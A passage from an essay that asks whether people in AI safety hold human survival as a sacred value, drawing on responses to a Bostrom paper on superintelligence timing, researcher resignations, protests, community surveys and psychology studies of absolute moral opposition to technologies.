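So the more careful versions do not favour launching at 97% risk, but in this case they still favour launching at a risk that would horrify most people in AI safety. The tolerable risk is higher if safety progress is slower or absent.

Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he favours building it quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. The launch could come earlier if the system kept passing safety tests, and later if it kept failing them. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, because waiting would then do less harm. Giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor would usually bring the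 launch forward, because they have less to lose and more to gain from it.

The paper says that its analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm. Bostrom said on LessWrong that it would be highly misleading to read the simplest model as showing that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. He also wrote there that he would not argue for the person-affecting view as the correct one. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", a set of moral theories that each get some say in a decision.

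### How people in AI safety responded

One LessWrong commenter, who favours faster AI development, welcomed the paper but predicted that the forum's users would receive it badly because it "violates a major taboo in the community". They said the taboo was against taking seriously the harm that a pause would do to billions of living people by delaying medical progress. If the commenter is right, people in AI safety should resent anyone who weighs the harm of delay, even someone who concludes that the delay is worthwhile.

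Much of the criticism was instead about what Bostrom had left out, which suggests that these critics did not think the calculation itself was forbidden. Several commenters asked why he had given so little attention to other ways of living longer. One pointed out that he had modelled safety progress in detail but had not estimated the chance of a breakthrough against ageing without superintelligence. Others mentioned cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology will revive them. Bostrom replied that hardly anyone chooses cryonics and that progress against ageing has been slow. Some commenters thought that a small group might keep the benefits for itself, or that superintelligence could bring fates worse than death.

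Another commenter programmed the basic model and asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their own life expectancy for all future generations. In the case above, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait increases from 9.4 to 19.6 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. Even a modest concern for the future therefore changes Bostrom's conclusions greatly. This is a strong objection to using them as a guide to policy, and the commenter made it by weighing one good against another.

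#### "Sociopathic", "malevolent" and "abhorrent"

Some people did respond with moral condemnation. Oliver Habryka compared the paper's ethical starting point to asking what someone should do if they want to stay alive and don't care about killing others, a goal he called "deeply sociopathic". This sounds like the outrage Tetlock describes, but Habryka also agreed that working out what different moral views imply is valuable, and he likes Bostrom's earlier papers on existential risk. He was angry about a moral premise that he thought settled the answer in advance, and said he was not objecting to the policy. He said he would react the same way to an equally weak paper on the other side, such as one that opposed AI because of job losses without asking whether job losses are bad.

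Someone else told Habryka that suggesting person-affecting views are selfish reflected poorly on him, since some very committed altruists hold them. Tetlock's theory predicts that a community will punish members who fail to condemn an offender, but here a member criticised Habryka for condemning too harshly. The same person gave Bostrom some credit for raising the possibility of a high-risk strategy, then added "for the record" that they disagreed with his conclusions. The disclaimer could be mild moral cleansing, or just as well a way to avoid being misunderstood.

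Another critic started from a footnote in which Bostrom allows P(doom) to mean the expected share of people who die. Under that definition, two deals have the same value in the simplest model. In one, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97% of people certainly die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second deal horrible, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children. The critic argued that a person who rejects the second deal should therefore reject the first too, and concluded that the paper mostly served to justify the choices of a "small, probably malevolent group" who would accept such a deal.

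Bostrom replied that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are the same. He also noted that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. His first point is reasonable, but it relies on a moral distinction that his model leaves out. The critic accepted that it was reasonable for him to explore the view, and apologised in case they had missed something in the paper. The critic's contempt was for people who would take the deal, not for Bostrom for raising it.

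Haggstrom's response is the hardest to classify. He calls accelerating AI abhorrent "given the present circumstances" and says that Bostrom's paper came as a shock. Yet he ranks Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. He also writes that one should consider both the pros and the cons of any action, so he does not object to weighing them. He objects to the missing consent and to Bostrom's choice of what to publish. Bostrom did the calculation for people alive today and left the one for future generations until later. Haggstrom fears that superintelligence might destroy everything before the second calculation appears, and he has nightmares about policymakers reading the paper in the meantime.

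Haggstrom's response is mostly anger at Bostrom's conduct, but it comes closer than the others to saying that Bostrom should not have asked the question. Someone who thought the subject should never be raised might also complain about timing and irresponsible publication, because those complaints sound more reasonable. One way to tell which objection Haggstrom holds would be to ask whether he would have minded a paper that contained both calculations. Bostrom says he planned to write one, but set the second half aside because it was getting too long.

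#### Outrage on the other side

The commenter who alleged a taboo also expressed moral outrage. They argued that if every potential future person counts, the billions now alive become "a rounding error", and they called this "a ghastly moral stance". They said they would reject it even if they thought faster AI development was riskier. They were as offended by this way of weighing lives as Habryka was by another. They may also hold a protected value, that nobody should let possible people outweigh real ones. But they said their case for acceleration depended in large part on the risk being low, so they do not favor faster progress regardless of the risk.

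The commenter's argument with others then turned to blame. One objected to saying that a pause would "harm" the sick, because the disease kills them and regulators merely fail to prevent their deaths. The first commenter replied that a government forcibly stopping AI companies from speeding up cures is like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head. If delay is a harm, campaigners for a pause are responsible for deaths, and outrage at them makes as much sense as outrage at reckless companies.

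#### What the length of the paper should have done

The administrator experiment suggests another way to interpret these responses, because an administrator's long deliberation made people angrier when the trade was taboo and less angry when it was tragic. Bostrom's paper has seven technical appendices, so he had plainly thought for a long time. If his critics had seen the trade as taboo, that should have made them angrier. One commenter, who was worried that the paper would encourage people to rush, said they respected its "depth and detail". Habryka dismissed the modelling as "fancy dress-up work" because he thought the assumptions had already determined the result, not because Bostrom had dwelt on the subject for too long.

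People in the field did not shun Bostrom either. He thanks ten people for comments on the paper, including Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk. Another LessWrong user shared the paper with a friendly summary, apparently unaware that Bostrom had posted it himself.

This evidence weakens the claim that merely stating the trade-off causes outrage, but it isn't decisive. Bostrom's comparison with surgery presents the choice as tragic, and Tetlock found that people often accept a trade-off presented that way. Even someone who holds survival sacred might therefore have discussed the paper calmly. A paper that weighed a small risk of extinction against cheaper software would be a better test. People on LessWrong also pride themselves on discussing uncomfortable ideas, so protesters on the street might have reacted differently.

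### A broken pledge

Anger at AI companies is even harder to interpret, because people may be reacting to what a company did rather than what it said. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Someone who had joined the company because of that pledge, or had defended it to sceptical friends, would have reason to be angry about the broken promise, whatever she thought about the value of survival.

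Comparing companies would help to separate anger about the promise from anger about the risk. Suppose a competitor takes the same risks but never promised to pause. If she is angrier at Anthropic, the extra anger is presumably about the promise. Whatever anger she feels towards both companies is about the risk, but this would not show that she holds survival sacred, since someone who had calculated the expected deaths could feel the same.

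Her attitude to the original pledge would be more informative. Anthropic's promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards implied that it would go ahead once it had them, and no safeguards remove all risk. Someone who refused any added risk of extinction should have objected to the pledge when Anthropic made it. If she praised the pledge and became angry only when the company dropped it, she was willing to accept some risk as long as the safeguards were adequate.

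The reason for the change also affects how people see the trade. If Anthropic raced ahead to earn more money, it would be trading safety for profit, which is taboo. It would be choosing between two risks of catastrophe if it raced ahead for fear that a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. A critic who doubts that explanation may be angry because she sees it as an excuse for trading safety for profit.

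### Stigma as a strategy

Some outrage may be deliberate, since there is a practical argument for treating the people who build AGI as moral offenders. AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, who care what their friends and colleagues think. Social disapproval can start at once and needs no government, whereas treaties take years to negotiate. If building AGI became as embarrassing as marketing cigarettes, fewer talented people would want to do it, and those who did would cost more to hire. By this argument, it is worthwhile to condemn even well-meaning researchers.

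Bostrom lists several ways a campaign for a pause could backfire. Agitation may radicalise some people, even to violence, and polarise opinion until sensible policy becomes impossible. AI companies may close ranks and push aside their own safety researchers. He also thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it results from a movement that stigmatises the very idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. That last point won't persuade people who want a permanent ban, but it should worry Yudkowsky and Soares, who want humanity to build superintelligence eventually.

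Stigma is also hard to target, so a safety researcher who joined an AI company to make it less dangerous would face the same disapproval as everyone else there. If she left, the company might become more reckless. Supporters of stigma can answer that her presence makes the company look responsible and helps it recruit, so her departure might do more good than her work. Which effect is larger depends on the company and on what she does there.

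Both sides of this argument appeal to results. Someone who would stop shaming researchers if it turned out to make AI more dangerous is using outrage as a tool, so her public anger is weak evidence of whether she holds survival sacred. Someone who would continue anyway is more likely to hold it sacred. In practice the two are difficult to distinguish, because deliberate outrage works best when it looks sincere, and a sincerely angry person can easily find a strategic reason for the anger afterwards.

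Not everyone in effective altruism favours shunning people who speed up AI. On the movement's main forum, one commenter told a founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, that they had no issue with the founder identifying as an effective altruist, assuming the founder's stated reasons for starting the company were sincere. The commenter wrote that reasonable people will disagree about the best actions on AI. Another commenter agreed, and added that the movement often treats campaigners from PauseAI and Stop AI as fringe figures. Two comments cannot show how the whole movement behaves.

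## What surveys, personal sacrifices and public writing can show

Without a direct study of people in AI safety, researchers have to rely on data gathered for other purposes. Such data is informative only if people who hold survival sacred would behave differently from people who weigh it against other values. Much of the most striking behaviour in AI safety doesn't distinguish the two groups, because both have reasons for it.

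### How far a proxy should move a guess

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of sacred valuers and 40% of calculators would give up their company shares to leave an AI company. An observer thinks a researcher is equally likely to be either, and then sees her give up her shares. Out of 100 people of each kind, 50 sacred valuers and 40 calculators would do the same, so the chance that she is a sacred valuer is 50 out of 90, or about 56%. The observer has learned very little about which kind she is, however much money she gave up.

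The ratio of the two percentages, here 1.25, determines how far the guess should move. An observer who first put the chance that such a researcher holds survival sacred at 10% should now put it at 12%.

Rare acts can have a much higher ratio. If 2% of sacred valuers and 0.2% of calculators would go on hunger strike, seeing someone do it should raise a 50% guess that she is a sacred valuer to 91%. For each colleague who doesn't, the same guess should fall only to 49.5%, because almost nobody of either kind would go on hunger strike.

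Several weak proxies can together provide stronger evidence if they are independent. Four of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.25, would raise a 50% probability to 71%. But they are seldom independent, since someone who resigns in protest is also likely to sign open letters and write angry posts for the same reason.

### The AE Studio survey

The survey item that most resembles a sacred value comes from the software company AE Studio. In early 2024 it surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and about 250 effective altruists outside that field. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the company recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale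 from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then predicted how their community would rate them.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports that about 70% of the researchers surveyed disagreed somewhat or strongly with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done." Many people in AI safety think that improving capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, brings the danger closer. About 65% of the researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals".

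The first statement is worded much like a protected value. It forbids a kind of act, sets no minimum probability and mentions no benefit that could justify an exception. Taken literally, it rules out research with a one-in-a-million chance of making AI slightly more capable.

The statement is a seriously flawed test of whether survival is sacred, though, because the research it forbids is meant to make AI safer. The choice is between two dangers, which makes it a tragic trade-off. Someone who felt a duty to protect humanity by any means could hold survival sacred and still disagree with the statement. Someone who only weighs costs and benefits could agree with it, if she thought such research usually does more harm than good. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, suggest that respondents disagreed because they thought capabilities were advancing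 so fast that alignment research would add little. So at most about 30% of the researchers surveyed accept this rule, including the undecided, but the result puts no upper limit on how many hold survival sacred.

The researchers also overestimated their community's hostility to capabilities work. They predicted that other researchers would see it as incompatible with safety work, when most did not. We should therefore be cautious about anyone's description of what people in AI safety consider unthinkable, including the LessWrong commenter's allegation of a taboo in response to Bostrom's paper. A researcher who finds a trade acceptable may keep quiet because she expects others to condemn her, and her silence makes the rule against it look more popular than it is.

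Effective altruists misjudged their own community in a similar way. On average, they rated the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 3.84 out of 5, but they predicted an average of 4.43. Only about a quarter agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, but they expected more than 40% to agree.

#### Support for a pause

More than 60% of the alignment researchers agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". When a forum user questioned the wording, Berg accepted that it could not distinguish people who wanted a full pause from those who wanted a dramatic slowdown. He said the aim was to find out whether researchers thought the current pace was acceptable. Support for either policy is weak evidence of a sacred value, because at a P(doom) of 5% even someone who weighs expected outcomes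 and counts only people alive today could favour a pause.

If at least 60% supported slowing AI and about 70% rejected the ban on risky alignment research, at least 30% did both. These people want AI to advance more slowly, but would accept some chance of speeding it up for better alignment research. The company has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could work out the exact overlap. It would also be worth checking whether the few who strongly agreed with the ban gave unusually absolute answers to other questions.

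Alignment researchers' low scores on traditionalism are probably weak evidence about whether they hold sacred values. Berg and colleagues associate traditionalism with rule-based ethics, but the scale mostly measures respect for authority and custom, and Tetlock found sacred values among liberal and socialist students, who would presumably also score low. Of the scores Berg and colleagues used to predict support for a pause, the most useful was how much a person valued liberty, so researchers' views on a pause may depend partly on how they feel about government control.

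The sample was young and about 90% male. People who read LessWrong and fill in surveys may also not be typical of the field. Berg told one critic that about 80% of the researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

### Surveys since 2024

The AE Studio survey is more than two years old. At the time, most of the researchers did not expect AGI within five years, and any who now expect it sooner may have changed their minds about a pause. Several later surveys have covered similar people, but none seems to have repeated the item about risky alignment research.

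The largest survey, the 2024 survey of effective altruists, had roughly 1,850 respondents. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that respondents rated how promising they found different causes and said how the movement should divide its resources among broad categories. Someone who held human survival sacred could still give a share to malaria, because refusing to trade something away doesn't require spending everything on it.

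A smaller survey from February 2026 covered people closer to the centre of the field. Before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees whether various kinds of work should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. On average, they wanted slightly fewer resources for work on the danger of AI seizing control (−0.14) and more for work to make the future better if humanity survives (+0.51).

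People who gave survival absolute priority would be unlikely to answer this way, though they might if they thought extra money could no longer reduce the risk by much. Some attendees may also have been rating how neglected each area was. The organisers did not ask attendees to divide a fixed sum, so nobody had to take money from one area to give to another.

Later in 2026, the research group CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning) ran 15 polls on the Effective Altruism Forum and received 1,444 votes. One poll asked whether work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) is more important at the margin than work on existential risks. Forum users averaged −1.2 on a scale from −5 to +5. A separate panel of 14 researchers averaged +1.2, but CaML had chosen many people who specialise in suffering or in non-human minds. The forum average shows mild disagreement, which suggests that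 most voters did not find the idea outrageous. But they were comparing two kinds of catastrophe, and might have reacted differently to an offer of money.

Polls with such short statements are also hard to interpret. One reader told CaML that their answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how the terms were defined.

A better question comes from *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of people working in national security. In it, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Setting a threshold above zero means accepting some risk of catastrophe in return for something else. If researchers put the same question to people in AI safety, a respondent who held survival sacred should set the threshold at zero or refuse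 to set one. The question would be better still with cheaper software in place of national leadership, since some people may hold their country's security sacred.

### Giving up shares

Surveys record only what people say, but someone who leaves an AI company may give up real money. Leaving is also one of the few proxies in which people refuse money for helping to build something they consider dangerous, rather than paying to reduce a danger that others create.

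Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and resigned in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing put about $2 million of his equity at risk, according to TIME. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. Getahun reports in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* that Altman said the company never used its power to cancel departing employees' shares. But Kokotajlo described the equity as something he had given up, and his expectation of losing it is better evidence of his values than the company's eventual conduct.

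He said he had joined OpenAI hoping it would behave more responsibly as it approached AGI, and left because he had lost trust in its leaders. He refused to sign because he wanted to be free to criticise the company. So he was at first willing to work for a company building AGI, provided it took enough care. When people on a forum asked whether the sacrifice had been worth it, he said he didn't know. Someone who had refused to trade away a sacred value would be more likely to find the question insulting.

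Someone who simply compared the expected number of lives saved could easily have made the same choice as Kokotajlo. At about $5,000 a life, $2 million given to the best health charities would save 400 people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 20 million would save the same number in expectation, counting only people alive today. If Kokotajlo thought that being free to speak would lower the risk by more than that, he could conclude that refusing to sign was better for humanity as a whole, though it cost his family a lot of money.

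Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon's shares would have vested (become his to keep) two months later, and that he still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* quotes his resignation post, in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

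Coxon could have kept the shares and issued the same warning if he had waited two months. He may have been unwilling to take part any longer, which would fit a sacred value, or he may have thought the warning too urgent to delay. Leaving early also made him more credible, and he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His post received more than 115 million views, which suggests that the added credibility helped his cause a good deal.

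His demands were not absolute either. He was optimistic about agreements between American companies on how fast to develop AI, and thought that preventing a global race might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on improving models. *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives more of the post, in which he calls entering the last stage of the race an arrogant gamble that should not start from a private company's internal Slack chat. This objection is close to the complaint about consent, and a more democratic decision might satisfy it.

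#### People who stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Coxon left the company, but Hubinger was still there when he replied, so the same fear evidently does not lead everyone to quit.

Many others have faced this choice. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks left within several months, so slightly more than half stayed. Those who left had various reasons, including other jobs. An employee who holds human survival sacred can tell herself that she is staying to protect it, even though accepting a salary and shares for building dangerous technology might look like a taboo trade-off. Staying is therefore weak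 evidence that someone doesn't hold survival sacred.

Employees can also try to slow AI development without leaving. In July, Fortune (2026) described a letter in which researchers at AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Someone who weighs risks against benefits would want this ability to control the pace, though it might be far too little for someone who refused any added risk.

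*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional walkout that could separate these motives better. Researchers at leading AI companies would pledge to stop work only if enough others did the same. Someone who weighs only the consequences, and thinks that leaving alone would achieve nothing, should sign and keep working until the others are ready. Someone who cannot bear to take part, whatever the effect, should leave at once. The choice would mostly test agent relativity, or concern about one's own part in a violation. It would not show whether a person would accept a small risk that someone else created.

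#### Hunger strikes and arrests

Some campaigners have risked their health or liberty instead of money. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop at once. Michaël Trazzi also went on hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, but he demanded only that the head of DeepMind say it would stop developing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. Police in San Francisco have also arrested members of Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

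So few people go on hunger strike that doing so could in principle be strong evidence, as in the invented example of 2% and 0.2%, but nobody knows the real percentages. A person who expects AI to kill her family within a few years has ordinary reasons to risk her health to prevent it, and loyalty to fellow campaigners can lead to the same sacrifice. People can also use an extreme method to make a moderate demand, as Trazzi did. Their willingness to risk their own lives also does not show what benefit to others would persuade them to accept a small risk to everyone.

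### Coding forum posts

Sacrifices are rare, but people in AI safety have written a lot in public, much of it in arguments about trade-offs. Researchers could turn this writing into data by having readers sort it into categories. They should start with threads where someone has stated a trade-off, such as the discussion of Bostrom's paper, because not mentioning a trade-off is different from refusing it.

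Each marker needs a strict definition. Coders should count "No benefit could ever justify any added risk" as refusal, but not "We can't risk extinction for cheaper software", because the writer may only think that cheaper software is worth too little. They should record quantity insensitivity only when a writer says that the size of a risk makes no difference, and record "no evidence" for the many writers who never mention its size. When a writer is angry, coders should note whether the anger is directed at the question, the answer or someone's conduct. They also need categories for the opposite behaviour, such as saying what benefit would justify added risk, giving an acceptable level of risk or stating terms for lifting a ban.

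The coders should not know what the study is about, because someone who expects zealotry will tend to find it. Researchers could remove names and replace "superintelligence" with "the technology", though coders would often guess the topic anyway. Two people should code each comment independently. The percentage of comments on which they agree can be misleading. Suppose each coder marks 5% of comments as refusals at random. They will still agree on about 90.5% of the comments, mostly because neither marked them as refusals. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance, and here it would be about zero.

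To interpret the results, researchers could use control topics, since the same writers have also argued about engineered pandemics, malaria and housing. If someone refuses every trade-off over pandemics as well as AI, she may hold survival sacred. If she refuses only over AI, she may object to the companies or to the technology itself. If she is just as absolute about housing, she probably writes that way about everything. Researchers could also compare AI safety forums with those of other campaigns, such as climate activism, to see whether the language is unusual for a movement.

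Three biases would remain even with careful coders.

- **Loud minorities.** Suppose that 50 absolutists on a forum write 20 comments each and 950 other people write one each. The absolutists are 5% of the users but write 51% of the comments. Researchers should therefore count people instead of comments, and even then they will miss everyone who only reads.
- **Moderation.** Moderators remove insults, and users vote down comments that break a forum's norms, so surviving comments may be calmer than their authors' feelings. On social media, anger often brings a larger audience. The same person might look like a calculator on LessWrong and an absolutist on X.
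- **Quotation of opponents.** People often repeat an absolute claim in order to attack it, and a word search would count the attack as support. Critics may also exaggerate what safety advocates believe. Coders have to read enough of the thread to know whose view they are recording.

CaML's voters left more than 100 comments explaining their choices. If researchers could match these comments to votes, they could check whether people whose comments sound absolute also choose the ends of the scale. The free-text answers in the AE Studio data are less useful because that survey asked what alignment research neglects and what a typical researcher is like, not what anyone would trade for safety.

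The table rates these proxies, along with the stated prices and the responses to Bostrom's paper. Power means how well a proxy separates sacred valuers from calculators. These ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured the percentages they depend on.

| Proxy | Marker addressed | Power | Availability | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that risky alignment research should not be done | Refusal | Low | Public data from 2024 | The benefit given up is itself safety |
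| Support for a pause | Refusal, indirectly | Very low | Several surveys | Calculators support it too |
| Ratings of how to divide resources | Refusal | Low to moderate | Published results from 2024 and 2026 | Most choices set one good cause against another |
| Highest acceptable risk of catastrophe | Refusal and quantity insensitivity | Moderate to high | Only from national security staff | Respondents may not believe a tiny risk |
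| Stated prices for reducing risk | Refusal | Low | Public forum threads | People who reject pricing do not reply |
| Giving up shares | Refusal | Low | A few public cases | Only publicised cases are known |
| Leaving without waiting for colleagues | Refusal, through agent relativity | Moderate | A proposal only | A lone exit can also attract useful publicity |
| Hunger strikes and arrests | Refusal, indirectly | Unknown | Very few cases | High P(doom) and loyalty to fellow campaigners |
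| Responses to Bostrom's paper | Outrage | Low to moderate | Public | He presented the choice as tragic |
| Coded forum posts | All three | Moderate, with control topics | Public, but nobody seems to have coded them | Loud minorities |

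## Measuring the markers directly

No one seems to have published a study of how people committed to AI safety answer sacred-value questions. In their surveys, Schubert and colleagues, AE Studio and the Institute for Security and Technology did not ask safety advocates whether they would accept a small added risk of extinction in return for an ordinary benefit, and none of them looked for all three markers in the same people.

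*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues with several versions from 2025 and 2026, comes closest to measuring the markers directly. It studies the American public's objections to everyday uses of AI.

### Moral opposition to AI art and companions

The researchers first measured moral language in American news headlines about AI from 2018 to 2024, and found about as much of it as in headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. One of the researchers, in a summary reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), puts the number of headlines at 69,890 and says the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines show how journalists write about AI, which may differ from what their readers think.

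In the surveys that followed, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed a given use outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, saying they would oppose the use even if it proved safe and beneficial. Most also showed quantity insensitivity and universalism, the view that a practice is wrong even where everybody accepts it. However, opponents were a minority for every use. If just over half of them were insensitive to consequences, that group would make up about 3% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% for the most opposed.

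The answers also varied with what the AI was used for. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal AI, but not for the remaining use, which was apparently chatbots.

People who moralised one use of AI tended to moralise the others. A single latent factor (an unobserved trait inferred from how answers correlate) fitted the data better than separate concerns about each use. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret this factor as a general moral feeling about AI, but general distrust of technology companies could produce the same pattern.

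Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, give a more pragmatic picture. Their 589 American participants each judged 12 out of 100 uses and treatments of AI. The researchers could predict very accurately how acceptable people would find a use from how many called it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or bad for accountability. This is compatible with a single moral factor, because that factor describes differences between people, while the study mostly explained differences between uses. Someone who dislikes all AI can still object more to an AI judge than to an AI painter. Participants ticked these qualities just before rating acceptability, which may have made their answers more consistent than their everyday judgements.

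The most impressive result in the moralisation preprint is that survey answers predicted how much people used AI up to 19 months later, even when using it would benefit them. The researchers invited earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days and gave them a task in which AI would help. For each standard deviation by which people had scored higher on moralisation, they used AI 42% less. (If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people.) This does not show that moral feeling caused the choice, because people who disliked AI in the first survey may already have been avoiding it, and so had less practice with it when the task came.

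### Four statements about modified food

The method comes from research on genetically modified food, and the psychologist Yoel Inbar worked on both. Scott and colleagues (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, adapted four statements from Baron and Spranca and asked Americans whether they agreed with each one as applied to "genetically engineering plants and animals":

- **Opposition.** "I do not oppose this."
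- **Consequences.** It should be illegal "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks from allowing it".
- **Quantity.** Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much, because "the amount doesn't matter".
- **Universality.** It would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought otherwise.

Scott and colleagues counted people as absolutists if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed with the statement about consequences. Of 803 people who answered consistently, 64% were opposed, and 71% of those were absolutists. The choice of statement made little difference. Figures in the supplement to the paper, *Absolute Opposition to GM*, put absolutists at about 77% of opponents by the quantity statement and 76% by the universality statement. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin report higher shares in Europe, with 87.4% of German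 opponents and 93.1% of French opponents insensitive to consequences.

The statements are hard to interpret without a comparison because the figures are so high. Scott and colleagues also asked about fishing in a way that kills dolphins, and 77% of those who opposed it were absolutists. If a survey found that three quarters of safety advocates wanted superintelligence banned whatever the benefits, they would be about as absolutist as ordinary Americans who oppose that kind of fishing.

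### What an absolute answer means

Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein doubt that these people are absolutists. In *No Absolutism Here* (2016), they reanalysed the food data and found that the more dangerous people thought modified food was, the more they wanted the government to restrict it. The relationship was stronger among the supposed absolutists (a coefficient of 0.56) than among other opponents (0.41). People who ignored consequences should have shown a weaker relationship or none.

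They also argue that respondents do not accept the question's premise. Most people would say that child prostitution should be illegal however great its benefits, but they can't imagine it having any, and they oppose it because it harms children. An opponent of genetically modified food who believes it causes cancer may be answering the same way.

Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016), in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, rejected the criticism. The statistical argument is the weaker one. Scott and colleagues had already noted that people may come to believe a technology is dangerous because they dislike it, which would produce the same correlation. Also, someone who wants a ban regardless of the danger may still call for stricter rules the more dangerous she thinks the technology is. The argument about the premise is harder to answer with survey statements.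 Researchers would need to randomly vary the stated risk and check whether people believed it.

Even sincere absolutists, who say that no benefit would change their minds, may be moved by an argument that answers their moral objection. Inbar and colleagues titled a 2019 talk *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, and the rest of the title says that this opposition "Responds Specifically to Moral Countering".

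Whether such opposition is reasonable is a separate dispute. The summary that Marginal Revolution reposted ends with the suggestion that someone who gives three reasons against AI, all of which fail under mild scrutiny, is probably feeling rather than thinking. The preprint offers some support for this, since moralisers usually justified their opposition in practical terms, but people with practical reasons would do that too. In a later essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that an absolute objection to AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralisation works.

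One of her co-authors thinks people should moralise as little as possible and keep their moral views open to evidence. Readers have replied that people may turn to moral language because AI developers gave them no say. One reader also questioned the claim that keeping AI's fiercest critics in the discussion is harder than getting its champions to build responsibly, because the studies did not compare the two.

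If a study found that safety advocates treat survival as sacred, that would not show they are wrong about AI, because an absolute rule can be well founded. One example, which Gray and Schein use for another purpose, is an absolute rule against child prostitution. Nobody thinks worse of its supporters for declining to weigh the benefits.

### The same statements applied to superintelligence

These results are very weak evidence of people's views on AI safety. A person can find AI companions repulsive without expecting AI to kill anyone. A safety researcher may use a chatbot all day while fearing later models, so her willingness to use AI in a task would not show how she values survival.

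The quantity and universality statements would also mislead, because someone who carefully weighs consequences would agree with both. If one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, building one is about as bad as building two, so she would agree that the amount doesn't matter. She would agree with the universality statement because a machine that kills everyone is just as dangerous in a country that approves of it.

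The statement about consequences is more useful, but its wording has to be exact. If it says "even if it proved safe", people who oppose superintelligence because it is dangerous no longer have a reason to object, and neither do people who hold survival sacred, since a safe system adds no risk. A person who would still want a ban objects to something else, such as machines replacing human work or judgement. If it says "however minor the risks", some risk remains, so someone who holds survival sacred could still object.

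A survey could therefore ask whether superintelligence should be illegal if it would bring enormous benefits and a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, and whether it should be illegal if it would bring the same benefits and no chance of extinction. Someone worried about the size of the risk should oppose a ban in both cases. Someone who holds survival sacred should want a ban only in the first case, and someone who objects to superintelligence itself should want one in both. Adding these two questions to any existing survey of the field would be an easy first step, but they would not distinguish a sacred value from an objection about consent or show what kind of benefit matters.

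### A ladder of falling risks

A fuller study would keep the benefit fixed and lower the risk step by step. Suppose an AI system would give people in rich countries $8.2 trillion worth of cheaper goods and entertainment. Charles Jones reports a value of $10 million per death prevented for Americans, and at that rate the benefit is worth as much as 820,000 lives. Someone who calculates should refuse the system while the expected loss is more than 820,000 lives and accept it once the loss is smaller. The table shows the expected loss at each step, both when counting only people alive today and when also counting 10¹⁶ future lives.

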